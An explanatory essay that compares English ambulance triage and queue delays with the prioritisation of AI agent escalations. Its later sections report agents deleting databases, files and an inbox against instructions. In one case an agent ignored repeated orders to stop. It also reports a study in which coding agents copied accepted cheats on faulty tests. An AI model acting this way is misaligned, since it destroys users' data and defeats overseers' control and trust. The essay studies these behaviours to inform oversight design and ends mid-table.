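Waits then grew rapidly, with the Category 2 average reaching about 40 minutes in 2021–22 and about 50 in 2022–23. The table gives the worst month and some later ones. The 2022–23 figures come from ITV News' *Some patients calling 999 to be redirected to GP or treatment centre* (2023), those for late 2025 from NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, and those for 2026 from NHS England.

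| Month | Category 1 average | Category 2 average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7 min | 18 min |
| December 2022 | 10 min 57 s | 92 min 54 s |
| January 2023 | 8 min 30 s | 32 min 6 s |
| November 2025 | 8 min 1 s | 32 min 46 s |
| December 2025 | 7 min 59 s | 32 min 43 s |
| March 2026 | 7 min 46 s | 26 min 18 s |
| July 2026 | 8 min | 29 min 49 s |

Services have not met the seven-minute standard since April 2021. They have met the other Category 1 standard, which is to reach 90% of patients within 15 minutes, every month since December 2024. Very long waits for these patients are therefore uncommon, but the average wait is about a minute over the seven-minute standard.

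In January 2023, NHS England and the government set a temporary 30-minute goal for the average Category 2 response time, although the 18-minute standard stayed in force. Services missed the temporary goal by less than three minutes in November and December 2025. In its October 2025 planning framework, NHS England lowered the goal to 25 minutes for 2026–27 and asked for a return to 18 minutes by March 2029. March 2026 had the fastest average in almost five years, but it was still above 25 minutes.

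National averages also hide large local differences. West Bridgford Wire's *EMAS response times improve but miss targets, board papers show* (2026) reports that the East Midlands service averaged 49 minutes 43 seconds for Category 2 calls in January 2026 and almost 39 minutes over the year.

The less urgent categories exceed their limits by more. In July 2026 the 90th percentile response time was four hours 20 minutes for Category 3, against a standard of two hours, and five hours 37 minutes for Category 4, against a standard of three hours. NHS England puts the average Category 3 response at almost two hours. Some of these patients are old people who have fallen and lie on the floor in pain until help arrives.

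### Separating the categories from the queue at the hospital

England sorted its ambulance calls the same way in December 2022 and January 2023, yet the average Category 2 response time fell by an hour between the two months. So the categories can't have caused the worst of the crisis.

Demand only partly explains slow responses. According to NHS England, December 2025 had the most incidents per day on record, yet the average Category 2 response time was about a third of what it had been three years earlier. *National Ambulance Data* (2026), from the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives (AACE), reports that services received about 30,000 calls a day in both June 2022 and June 2026 but answered them 36 seconds faster on average in 2026. A month of slow call answering could cancel the half-minute that London's opening questions saved in identifying cardiac arrests.

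Time lost at hospitals is a better explanation. A crew can't leave until hospital staff take over the patient, which is supposed to happen within 15 minutes. In February 2023, after two months of improvement, about 30,000 handovers still took an hour or longer, three times as many as in February 2019. AACE's *National Ambulance Data* (2023) puts the total loss from delays that month at 77,000 ambulance jobs. London Ambulance Service's *Public Trust Board* (2023) papers report that London lost 24,151 hours, or 2,012 ambulance shifts, in the last two months of 2022. The service's average Category 2 response time then fell by about 50 minutes, which it attributed partly to fewer calls and less pressure on the wider system.

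Handovers have since become faster, but they still take a lot of crews' time. In July 2026 the average handover took 28 minutes 7 seconds, and crews took 388,469 patients to emergency departments. Time beyond 15 minutes per handover totalled at least 85,000 hours that month, or 19,000 a week, which is about 14 times the rough estimate of the time Dispatch on Disposition saves.

A small loss of vehicle time can cause a large increase in waiting. In the simplest model of a queue, with one vehicle and calls that arrive at random, the average wait is

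job length × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of time the vehicle is busy. At 80% busy, the wait is four times the length of a job. If handover delays make every job 15% longer, the vehicle is busy 92% of the time and the wait more than triples. A real service has many vehicles and much shorter waits, but they grow in the same way as the spare capacity disappears.

When ambulances are short, the categories affect who waits longer. The average Category 1 response time was 41% longer in December 2022 than in March 2026, while the Category 2 average was three and a half times as long. Dispatchers were protecting the patients most harmed by each minute of delay, as the redesign intended. But prioritising those patients didn't add ambulances, and Category 2 includes people with heart attacks and strokes.

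### When waits are long enough to matter

The research behind the ARP mostly compared patients on either side of an eight- or eleven-minute limit, so it provides little evidence about a wait of an hour and a half. The table applies the earlier estimates for heart attack and stroke to longer delays, assuming that a late ambulance delays treatment by the same amount. The heart attack column is for patients with a 6% risk of dying within a year, and the stroke column is for patients who can have the clot-dissolving drug.

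| Extra wait | Heart attack: extra deaths within a year, per 10,000 | Stroke: extra patients with a significant disability, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 4 | 15 |
| 12 minutes (July 2026 average compared with the standard) | 18 | 60 |
| 75 minutes (December 2022 average compared with the standard) | 120 | 375 |

Ambulance services took 1,796 people with the most urgent kind of heart attack to hospital in October 2025. If that many people each waited 75 minutes longer, about 21 more would die within a year. The stroke figure may be too low, because a long enough delay takes the patient past the time limit for the drug. These figures are extrapolations, but they show why the claim that speed matters for only a few patients is roughly right for a delay of three minutes but badly wrong for one of 75.

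Direct counts of the harm are hard to find. AACE used to publish a monthly estimate of how many patients handover delays might have harmed. The estimate for February 2023 was 26,000, and AACE's *National Ambulance Data* (2022) put the number at risk of severe harm in January 2022 at over 3,000. Nobody examined those patients, but in 2021 clinicians had reviewed 470 people who waited more than an hour outside hospital on one January day, and judged that 85% had potentially come to some harm and 9% to severe harm. AACE seems to have applied the same rate to later months, since 85% of 30,000 is about 26,000.

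That review had no comparison group and took place at the height of a Covid wave. It covered patients who already had an ambulance crew with them, so its estimate leaves out people still waiting at home without a crew, the group most relevant to Category 2.

The most alarming figure from that winter has a similar problem, because it does not measure the effect of waiting for an ambulance. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported a warning from the president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine that 500 people a week could be dying because of delays in emergency care. The underlying research, published by Jones and colleagues in 2022, linked long waits for a hospital bed to about one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after they arrived. This is good evidence that a blocked hospital is dangerous, but the waits it studied began after patients had reached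 the hospital.

Individual cases show the connection more directly. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which investigated failures in NHS care, looked into the case of a patient who was unconscious at home, then spent more than three hours in an ambulance outside the emergency department and went from there to intensive care. In 2022 Andrew Cox, a coroner in Cornwall, sent the health secretary a report on four deaths after ambulance delays, and pointed to hospitals full of people waiting for care elsewhere. Coroners write such reports when they think action could prevent further deaths. The reports can establish that delay contributed to a particular death, but not how often this happens, because many deaths never reach a coroner.

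### Half of all incidents in one category

In December 2025 Category 2 contained 429,416 of 846,263 incidents, or 51%, according to NHS Providers. In March 2026 it contained 403,642 of 811,827, or 50%. The trial's Amber group had been too large, and splitting it reduced that problem but did not solve it.

A middle category this large does little harm when there are enough ambulances to reach everyone in it within 18 minutes, because the order hardly matters. When the average wait is an hour, a dispatcher who sends ambulances in order of call time may send the next one to someone with a bad headache while a stroke patient who rang ten minutes later keeps waiting.

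In this invented example, ten Category 2 patients are waiting and a vehicle becomes free every six minutes. Six of the patients have conditions that get worse quickly. The other four may not need an ambulance, and telephone advice would serve two of them just as well. The two groups are evenly mixed in the queue. The table shows average waits for patients who get a vehicle.

| How the service handles the queue | Six urgent patients | Others who get a vehicle |
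|---|---|---|
| By time of call | 33 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Urgent patients first | 21 minutes | 51 minutes |
| By time of call, with two resolved by telephone | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Urgent first, with two resolved by telephone | 21 minutes | 45 minutes |

Reordering the queue helps the urgent patients most, but the average wait across all ten patients stays at 33 minutes. Resolving calls by telephone shortens the wait for everyone else, but a clinician must correctly decide which two patients don't need a visit. England has relied mainly on resolving calls by telephone.

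### How Category 2 segmentation works

Category 2 segmentation, which NHS England now calls streaming, began with trials in London and the West Midlands in the winter of 2022–23. A national advisory group on call priorities divided the Category 2 codes into two lists. Calls on one list go straight to dispatch, while a clinician may review calls on the other before a vehicle leaves. East of England Ambulance Service calls the immediate-dispatch group Cat2A and the review groups Cat2B and Cat2C, according to its *Changing our response to C2 calls*.

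Suppose the software gives a call a code on the review list at 2 p.m. Under NHS England's January 2026 rules, the service can delay dispatch until 2.05 while a clinician called a navigator reads the details. The navigator can send the call for dispatch or select it for validation, where another clinician rings the patient and makes a fuller assessment. The rules allow another ten minutes for validation. If the time runs out at 2.15, the call automatically returns to its original position in the dispatch queue.

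Keeping the original position is an important safeguard. The hold then does harm only if the patient needed an ambulance after all and one was available in the 15 minutes before 2.15.

Services under extreme pressure can extend the holds to ten minutes for the navigator and 30 for validation. This can add as much as 40 minutes when patients are already waiting longest, but the extra hold may delay patients little because a vehicle is least likely to be free then. At such times, services can also review Category 2 codes that are normally exempt, which is riskier because the advisory group deliberately left those codes off the list.

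Some services began with a more cautious version. The slides for SECAmb's *C2 Segmentation Training* (2025) tell dispatchers to send any available ambulance even if the call is awaiting review. The call stays visible on the dispatch list, changes colour as time passes, and looks like an ordinary Category 2 call again if no navigator has reviewed it after 30 minutes. HSJ's *National rollout for triage scheme which cut ambulance journeys* (2023) reports that London, the South West and the East Midlands also sent vehicles as soon as they could, while the West Midlands held some calls for up to 23 minutes. The current national rules are closer to the West Midlands approach, with a shorter limit in normal conditions.

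### Results of the trials

About 40% of Category 2 calls were suitable for review, and nearly half of the patients who received a callback in the first two trials were advised to use something other than an ambulance, according to The Independent. If every suitable patient had received a callback with the same result, about a fifth of Category 2 calls, or a tenth of all incidents, would have needed no ambulance. HSJ reports that the pilot cut journeys by only 4%. The gap is probably mainly due to ambulances arriving before a clinician had finished the assessment, which happened in many cases. NHS England officials thought more clinicians would increase the benefit.

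Hiring clinicians to call patients back is likely to save more staff time than it uses. If a clinician handles three callbacks an hour and half of those patients turn out not to need an ambulance, an hour on the telephone saves around five hours of crew time, because each ambulance job takes two people about 100 minutes. The true saving would be smaller, because some patients ring again and others need a visit from another service's staff, but it could fall by more than half and still be worthwhile.

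In 40% of Category 2 calls, a clinician might now reasonably ask whether the patient needs an ambulance at all, which also suggests that the category has moved far from its original 15-minute test. The reviewers' caution about uncertain codes probably explains much of this. It was sensible for each code, but across thousands of calls it put many patients with doubtful need in the same queue as stroke patients.

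NHS England told HSJ that the pilots had produced no adverse incidents. This evidence has the same weakness as the claim about 14 million calls. A patient whom a clinician wrongly redirects to a GP may end up in hospital the next day without anyone linking the two events.

Researchers can look for such cases by linking telephone assessments to hospital records. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage* did this for three providers in North West England, to find patients who went to an emergency department or were admitted within 24 hours. It also examined patients whom a clinician had moved to a lower level of urgency. These patients had called NHS 111, so the results can't answer the question for Category 2, but the same method could. In 2025, an MP asked what assessment the government had made of extending the London and West Midlands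 pilots nationally. The health minister Karin Smyth replied that it had made none (*Ambulance Services*, 2025). Services had been instructed to adopt segmentation about two years earlier.

Services now close far more calls by telephone than they did during the ARP trials. The share was 19.8% in July 2026, the second highest on record. The share of incidents ending in a journey to an emergency department was lower only in April 2020. Some of the increase in telephone closures must come from segmentation, but services also review Category 3 and 4 calls, so the national figures don't show how much. They also can't show how many patients whose calls were closed by telephone needed an ambulance after all.

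### Wales divides its categories, England keeps four

In July 2025 the Welsh ambulance service split its top category in two. Purple is for people in cardiac or respiratory arrest, and Red is for people at high risk of either, for example from major bleeding. The main measure for Purple is how many patients have a heartbeat again before they reach hospital. It replaced the old target of reaching 65% of Red calls within eight minutes. The Welsh government still expects a typical response in six to eight minutes.

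The second phase divides calls below Red into Orange, Yellow and Green, with Orange for time-sensitive conditions such as stroke and the most urgent heart attacks. According to its papers, the Welsh Ambulance Service's *Quality, Patient Experience and Safety Committee* (2025) examined the coding on 10 October 2025. The launch and its impact assessments then went to the service's *Extraordinary Trust Board Meeting* (2025) on 23 October.

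Orange comes much closer than Category 2 to grouping patients by their delay curve. It puts stroke patients ahead of people whose need for an ambulance is uncertain, which English segmentation does only briefly and indirectly. But it also carries a greater risk of under-triage. If a call handler fails to recognise a stroke, the patient may be placed in Yellow, behind every Orange call. In England the same patient might still be in Category 2, because that category includes so many uncertain cases. The Welsh system depends on staff recognising these conditions by telephone, or on clinicians catching the mistakes quickly.

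Early monthly results for Purple calls will be a poor test of the reform. English crews attempted resuscitation on 2,723 patients with a known outcome in November 2025, and 29% had a pulse on arrival at hospital. At the same rates, Wales would have about 150 attempts a month, and chance alone could shift its monthly figure by seven percentage points in either direction. Detecting a plausible improvement would take a year or more of data, and separating it from changes in bystander CPR would take longer.

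England has kept its four categories and their 2017 standards. NHS England's specification for 2026–27 requires every service to use Category 2 streaming and to increase the share of calls that clinicians resolve by telephone. The specification is due for review during 2026, but the planning targets for the years to March 2029 aim for the existing 18-minute average for Category 2, with no separate standard for heart attacks or strokes. A service could meet that average by reaching the least urgent half of Category 2 in six minutes and the most urgent half in 30 minutes.

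## Which AI escalations lose value while they wait

Suppose an AI agent messages its supervisor about deleting a customer database. If the agent has stopped to ask permission, the database is safe while the agent waits for an answer. If the deletion is running, more records may be lost every second. If it finished last night, the records are gone whether the supervisor reads the message now or in an hour. The same data is at stake in all three cases, so ranking escalations by severity would give the messages equal priority.

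The ARP's reviewers asked whether one more minute, 15 more minutes or another hour would change a patient's outcome. A similar test for AI escalations is to ask what a human could do in the next minute that would be worth less later. The answer depends mainly on what happens while the request waits.

| While the request waits | What a prompt answer saves | When delay becomes costly |
|---|---|---|
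| The agent has stopped and nothing else changes | Idle time | Gradually, at a steady rate |
| The agent carries on with a guess | Work that someone would have to redo | Within a few steps on short tasks, later on long ones |
| Damage is under way | Whatever the agent has not yet deleted, spent or leaked | Anywhere from seconds to days |
| An outside deadline is closing | The chance to act at all | Just before the last moment when the work still fits |
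| A person in the conversation may be in danger | Possibly a life | Unknown, but perhaps within minutes |
| The harm is over | Usually nothing | Hours or days, if ever |

Nobody has measured how an escalation's value changes with delay in most of these situations. Researchers have run a timing experiment on agents that carry on with a guess, and news reports give rough rates for some kinds of damage.

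### The agent has stopped

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Only one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for missing passwords or access, and 11% to get approval for an action.

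An agent that works for 45 seconds and then waits 15 minutes for an answer is idle 95% of the time. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps asking for approval. The wait delays the work but doesn't make it worse. The loss grows steadily, like the pain of an untreated broken hip, and it grows slowly if the user has other things to do. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who keeps three or four sessions going at once and checks in when necessary, so one stalled session doesn't stop the others.

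A request can be serious without being urgent. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though the figure is rough because its Claude model judged each action separately. When an agent asks before taking such an action, the request deserves a careful answer, but nothing irreversible happens while the agent waits.

Answering these requests quickly can even be harmful. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Most single actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, but an experiment suggests that people stop reading the requests.

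A research company recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than people working on their own code, but the gap is probably too large for that alone to explain. A service that measured how quickly people answered permission requests would reward the behaviour that let most of the dangerous commands through.

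Anthropic's auto mode checks actions automatically, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones, often without involving the user. Cursor, another maker of coding tools, reports that its own check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats using it have at least one interruption. Checks like these leave people with fewer requests to answer, so they can spend longer on each.

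### The agent carries on with a guess

Some agents keep working when their instructions are incomplete. An agent preparing a quarterly report might assume calendar quarters when the user meant financial ones, then build several tables on that assumption. The later the correct answer arrives, the more work depends on the guess.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They gave an agent tasks with a piece of information missing, such as the goal or the source of the data, and supplied it after the agent had done 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of steps. The agent could not ask for it sooner. Each combination of task and model got three attempts, and the table gives the percentage of combinations in which at least one attempt succeeded.

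| When the information arrived | Goal, short tool tasks | Goal, code repair | Data source, short tool tasks | Data source, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80 | 83 | 57 | 83 |
| After 10% of steps | 78 | 86 | 46 | 100 |
| After 30% | 50 | 81 | 36 | 92 |
| After 50% | 44 | 67 | 36 | 79 |
| After 70% | 39 | 81 | 32 | 79 |
| After 90% | 39 | 71 | 25 | 75 |
| Never | 40 | 46 | 33 | 63 |

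On short tool tasks, learning the goal after 30% of the steps brought only about a quarter of the benefit of learning it after 10%. In code repair, learning the goal after 90% of the steps still brought more than half of the benefit of learning it after 10%, though learning the data source that late brought only about a third of its benefit at 10%. According to the article's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. That is true of data sources on short tool tasks but false for code repair.

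Each figure is uncertain because it is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model. In code repair, agents did better when they learned the data source slightly late than when they had it from the start, probably by chance. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may recover better from a wrong start. But the large drop for missing goals makes sense, because the short tasks took only 6 to 20 steps and usually had one correct approach.

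Gulati and colleagues measured delay in steps, so nobody yet has this curve in minutes. If a step takes ten seconds, a 20-step task lasts just over three minutes, and 30% of it is over after one minute. A person who answers in five minutes is too late to help. At the same speed, a 120-step code repair would last 20 minutes, so an answer after five minutes would arrive a quarter of the way through.

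Much of the delay can also come before anyone sees a question. In 300 sessions of simulated office work where agents were free to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, with their first questions coming on average 43% and 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An instant reply can't recover the work already done by then, just as a fast ambulance can't make up for a call handler recognising a cardiac arrest late. It is unclear how much harm these late questions do, because the timing of an answer about the goal made no consistent difference in the office tasks.

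Stopping to ask isn't always better than guessing. Suppose an answer takes W minutes to arrive, the guess has a probability q of being wrong, and undoing the wrong work takes c minutes. An agent that stops finishes W minutes late. An agent that carries on finishes W + c minutes late if the guess is wrong and on time if it is right, so its expected delay is

q × (W + c)

If the answer takes 15 minutes and cleaning up after a wrong guess takes 15, carrying on with a guess is quicker unless the guess is wrong more than half the time. If the clean-up takes 45 minutes, carrying on is quicker only when the guess is wrong less than a quarter of the time. Both thresholds hold only if a late correction fully repairs the work, which the results for short tool tasks give good reason to doubt. This calculation also can't justify guessing about anything irreversible.

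### Damage is under way

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent did this with a single request to Railway, which hosted the data.

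The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to read an alert and stop it. The founder, Jeremy Crane, says he notified Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether the company could recover the data. Railway had recovered it by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The chance to prevent the loss disappeared within seconds, but the harm from the outage to PocketOS and its customers grew over hours. During those hours, the person to reach was someone at Railway who could restore the data.

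Other deletions take long enough for a person to stop them partway. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code removed 48,218 files from a live project in that time. The claim comes from a Reddit post that Reddit no longer shows, so it is weak evidence, but the speed is plausible for an agent. If the deletions ran at a steady rate, stopping the agent after one minute would have saved about 20,000 files, while stopping it after two minutes would have saved none.

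A person also needs a way to stop the agent. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to take no action until she agreed. It began deleting her inbox anyway. Tom's Hardware reports that she twice ordered it to stop, in different words, before she ended its processes on the computer. She couldn't do that from her phone, and Fortune (2026) quotes her as writing that she had to run to the machine "like I was defusing a bomb".

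Yue noticed the problem in time and responded at once, but her messages didn't stop the agent. She was like a paramedic who arrives by motorbike when the patient needs an ambulance. Measuring her response time only up to her first message would leave out the part of the delay that mattered. When an agent is already causing damage, response time should be measured until the agent stops.

Spending shows most clearly how the urgency of damage differs from its size. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant, in which a financial company's accounting agent failed to process a corrupted record and kept retrying. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reports that an AI coding project at Amazon cost $1.8 million over nearly five months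 before anyone noticed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that the head of the software company Maxio was out at dinner when he discovered an agent's weekend bill.

| Agent | Total cost | Period | Average cost per minute | Cost of waiting 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | Under an hour | Over $830 | Over $12,500 |
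| Amazon project | $1.8 million | Nearly five months | About $8 | About $125 |
| Maxio agent | $1,000 | A weekend | About 35 cents | About $5 |

The last two columns assume steady spending. Amazon lost 36 times as much as the financial company, but each minute of delay cost it about a hundredth as much. If alerts about all three had arrived together, the one about the accounting agent should have come first. The Amazon alert could have waited until the next morning, when acting on it would still have avoided more than 99% of the bill. Amazon's problem was that nobody noticed the bill for nearly five months.

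It is harder to predict how quickly escalating a leak loses value. A confidential file on a public website does no harm until someone finds it, and after that removing it may not help. That could happen in the first minute or never, so it makes sense to treat a fresh leak as urgent.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count shows that such incidents happen repeatedly, but not what share of sessions they affect, because it leaves out the sessions that went well.

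### An outside deadline is closing

When a task has a deadline, an answer keeps its full value until there is only just enough time left to finish the work, then loses it suddenly. If an application is due at 5 p.m. and the agent needs 40 minutes to finish it after a human chooses between two versions, an answer at 4.15 is as good as one at noon, but an answer at 4.30 is too late.

Railway created a deadline of this kind after the PocketOS deletion. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that a deletion request from software used to take effect at once. Data now stays recoverable for 48 hours after any such request. An alert about a mistaken deletion can therefore wait overnight if it arrives in the first hour, but needs immediate attention if it arrives in the 48th.

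Anyone who knows the deadline and how long the remaining work will take can calculate this curve without an experiment. The escalation has to include both the deadline and that estimate, and its priority has to rise as time runs out. A fixed category, such as the one an ambulance call gets from its code, would be wrong for most of the wait.

Some deadlines have effectively been missed before anyone reports the problem. In October 2026 an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished version of a season of *The Challenge*, a Swedish reality show. The broadcaster postponed the premiere, and TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts the lost work at "hundreds of days". With that much work to redo, learning of the deletion 15 minutes sooner could not have saved the premiere date.

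### A person in the conversation may be in danger

OpenAI lets ChatGPT users name a Trusted Contact, an adult whom the company can alert if it sees a serious risk of self-harm. According to IT Brief New Zealand, when the monitoring software detects a possible crisis, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out to that person directly and suggests how to begin. Trained staff review the case before any alert goes out, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. The alert asks the contact to check in on the user and does not include the conversation.

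An hour may be too long for the people in most danger. In 2009, Deisenhammer and colleagues reported on 82 people interviewed after a suicide attempt. Almost half said they had acted within ten minutes of first thinking of suicide in that episode. The finding relies on memories of a distressing moment and covers only survivors who reached a clinic, but it suggests that some crises develop on the timescale of a Category 1 call.

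OpenAI's procedure puts every alert through human review because a mistaken one would reveal something very private and couldn't be taken back. The ARP faced the same conflict between accuracy and speed, but it allowed longer assessment only because the opening questions first picked out the patients who couldn't wait. A shorter review when someone describes an attempt in progress would follow the ambulance services' logic more closely, although a friend who may be asleep or in another city is a poor substitute for an emergency service.

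Only the automatic message works within seconds, and it doesn't depend on the reviewers. Nobody has measured how often it leads people to contact someone, or how a user's risk changes with each minute of review. Randomly delaying reviews would be indefensible, but a company could compare outcomes when reviews happened to be fast or slow, as researchers have done with ambulances. Severity would confound this comparison too if reviewers dealt with the most alarming conversations first.

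Threats against other people need a different response. The person in danger is outside the conversation, may not know about the threat, and gains nothing from a message that encourages the user to talk to a friend. No one has measured how outcomes change with delay in these cases either.

### The harm is over, or appears to be

The deletion in the Swedish case was long finished when Landymore (2026) reported it in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. An alert about it would have been among the most serious the production company ever received, but a human who opened it at once could not have prevented any of the loss. Like the ambulance calls about unexpected deaths, the alert would rank near the top for severity but gain very little from a fast response.

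Someone should still check quickly that the harm is over. Deleted files may be recoverable until new data overwrites them, and an agent that has wiped one folder may be about to wipe another. This check takes a minute or two. If there is nothing left to save or stop, the investigation can wait for the people best able to carry it out.

Bad work that other agents can see is a less obvious exception. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied cheating in teams of coding agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail, along with instructions to report such a problem and not to write code that merely tricked the test. In most of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier work.

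Of the agents who saw a cheat in that record that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Every agent that later opens the record may repeat an accepted cheat, even though a supervisor who learns of it might reasonably treat it as a finished event.

A quick verdict may not stop cheating from spreading between AI agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer judged each piece of work before the next agent saw it, and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who saw those cheats, 59 (34%) still went on to cheat. The verdict was already in the record when they opened it, so a human reviewer could not have delivered it sooner.

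Seeing a rejected cheat may not have caused all of this. Elsewhere in the study, agents with an empty record cheated in 133 of 408 cases (33%) when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and in only four of 68 (6%) without that sentence. Some of the 59 might therefore have cheated anyway. A cleaner comparison used the same accepted cheat with and without a note that an audit had later reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. The note cut copying from 96% to 68%, a worthwhile reduction, but most agents still copied the cheat.

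Warnings from honest agents worked better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat when it had no label, but 82% copied it when the record showed it as accepted. An escalation about suspicious work should therefore reach a human, or at least hold the work back, before the system accepts the work.

Vaid also placed one persistent cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of ordinary agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% (21 of about 190) in the first round after the cheat to 30% (57) three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was only 12% after the same three rounds. This is the closest result to a delay curve for misconduct that spreads, but it measures delay in rounds of work rather than minutes.

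The risk also varies with the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and none of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on a second problem. Where cheating spreads, removing the bad work from the shared record seems more promising than labelling it, though Vaid did not test this.

### When a pause does more than a fast human

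An automatic pause can help with an AI escalation in roughly the way that telephone advice on chest compressions helps with a cardiac arrest before the crew arrives. The pause stops the agent from causing more damage until a human can decide what to do, though it doesn't repair the damage already done. If the human takes 15 minutes to respond, the wait adds only 15 minutes of idle time.

The advantage is greatest when damage happens faster than people can react. Software that paused the agent in the TechRadar story after 1,000 deletions would have stopped it in about two seconds and saved 98% of the files, while a person who stopped it after a minute would have saved 42%. A $500 spending limit would have halted the accounting agent within about 36 seconds, while a person who took five minutes would have let it spend more than $4,000. Churchill likewise concludes that an agent with access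 to money needs a spending limit that halts it as well as a dashboard that shows the bill. For the Amazon project, by contrast, a daily email would have worked almost as well as a pause, provided somebody read it.

A pause also doesn't depend on a tired person noticing the danger. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check missed 116, and the human testers caught only six of those. Asking people to approve every action as well would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People would probably do more good reviewing the few actions the check had already stopped, because they would know there was something to look for, though the experiment did not test that.

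Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices in which the check intervened before Claude acted. In one, Claude was about to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training work running on hundreds of processors. In another, Claude tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the third, Claude was about to give an account full administrative control when the user had asked for permission to read bills. Claude then found a safer method or asked the user. Companies tend to pick successes for announcements like this, but in each case the check gave the human as long as necessary to decide, which an alert sent after the action could not have done.

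A false alarm from an AI does less harm than one in an ambulance service, because an unnecessary pause delays only one task. It therefore makes sense for an AI to pause on fairly weak evidence when the possible damage is large and would happen quickly. The number of pauses that need a human still has to be limited, because too many would bring back what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, when people stop paying attention to what they approve.

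Some situations get worse if the agent stops. A pause may cause it to miss an outside deadline. An agent halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable, and one that is defending a network against an attack may be preventing more harm than it causes. Ending a conversation with someone who is thinking of suicide could remove the only help they have at that moment, so the agent should keep talking by default and point them towards other people. Designers need to decide in advance which state is safe for each kind of work, because a pause that takes effect in a second leaves no time to decide.

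An undo window, like Railway's 48 hours, protects data even when neither software nor a human recognises the danger in time. It has to cover every route an agent can use. Railway's dashboard already had the window when an agent deleted the PocketOS database, but the agent used an older route that lacked one. An undo window can't undo a leak once someone has copied the secret, so software has to check for leaks before the data leaves.

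## Sorting a queue of AI escalations, with numbers

Automatic pauses and undo windows limit the damage while an escalation waits, but somebody still has to answer it. An organisation that runs many agents therefore has to decide which requests its staff open first. In an invented example, five reviewers handle escalations, each request takes four minutes on average, and 72 arrive every hour. The reviewers could handle 75 an hour, so they are busy 96% of the time.

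### What a fast lane does to the waits

In this example, requests arrive at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. Reviewers finish the request they are working on, then take the oldest one in the fast lane, or the oldest in the slow lane if the fast lane is empty.

*Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (Cobham, 1954) derived the average wait in this kind of queue. Technion's *Recitation 13*, a set of teaching notes from the Israeli university, gives the formula for lane k as

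Wₖ = C ÷ [Nμ × (1 − σₖ₋₁) × (1 − σₖ)]

- Wₖ is the average wait before a reviewer opens a request in lane k, where lane 1 goes first.
- N is the number of reviewers (5), and μ is how many requests each can finish in an hour (15).
- σₖ is the share of the reviewers' total capacity that lanes 1 to k use between them, and σ₀ is zero.
- C is the probability that a new request finds every reviewer busy.

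With a = 4.8 (the 72 requests divided by μ) and ρ = 0.96 (the share of capacity in use), C comes from the Erlang formula:

C = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + a³/3! + a⁴/4! + X), where X = a⁵ ÷ [5! × (1 − ρ)]

This gives C = 0.902. If 1% of requests go in the fast lane, σ₁ is 0.0096, so W₁ is 0.902 ÷ (75 × 0.9904) hours, or about 44 seconds.

| Share in the fast lane | Average wait, fast lane | Average wait, slow lane |
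|---|---|---|
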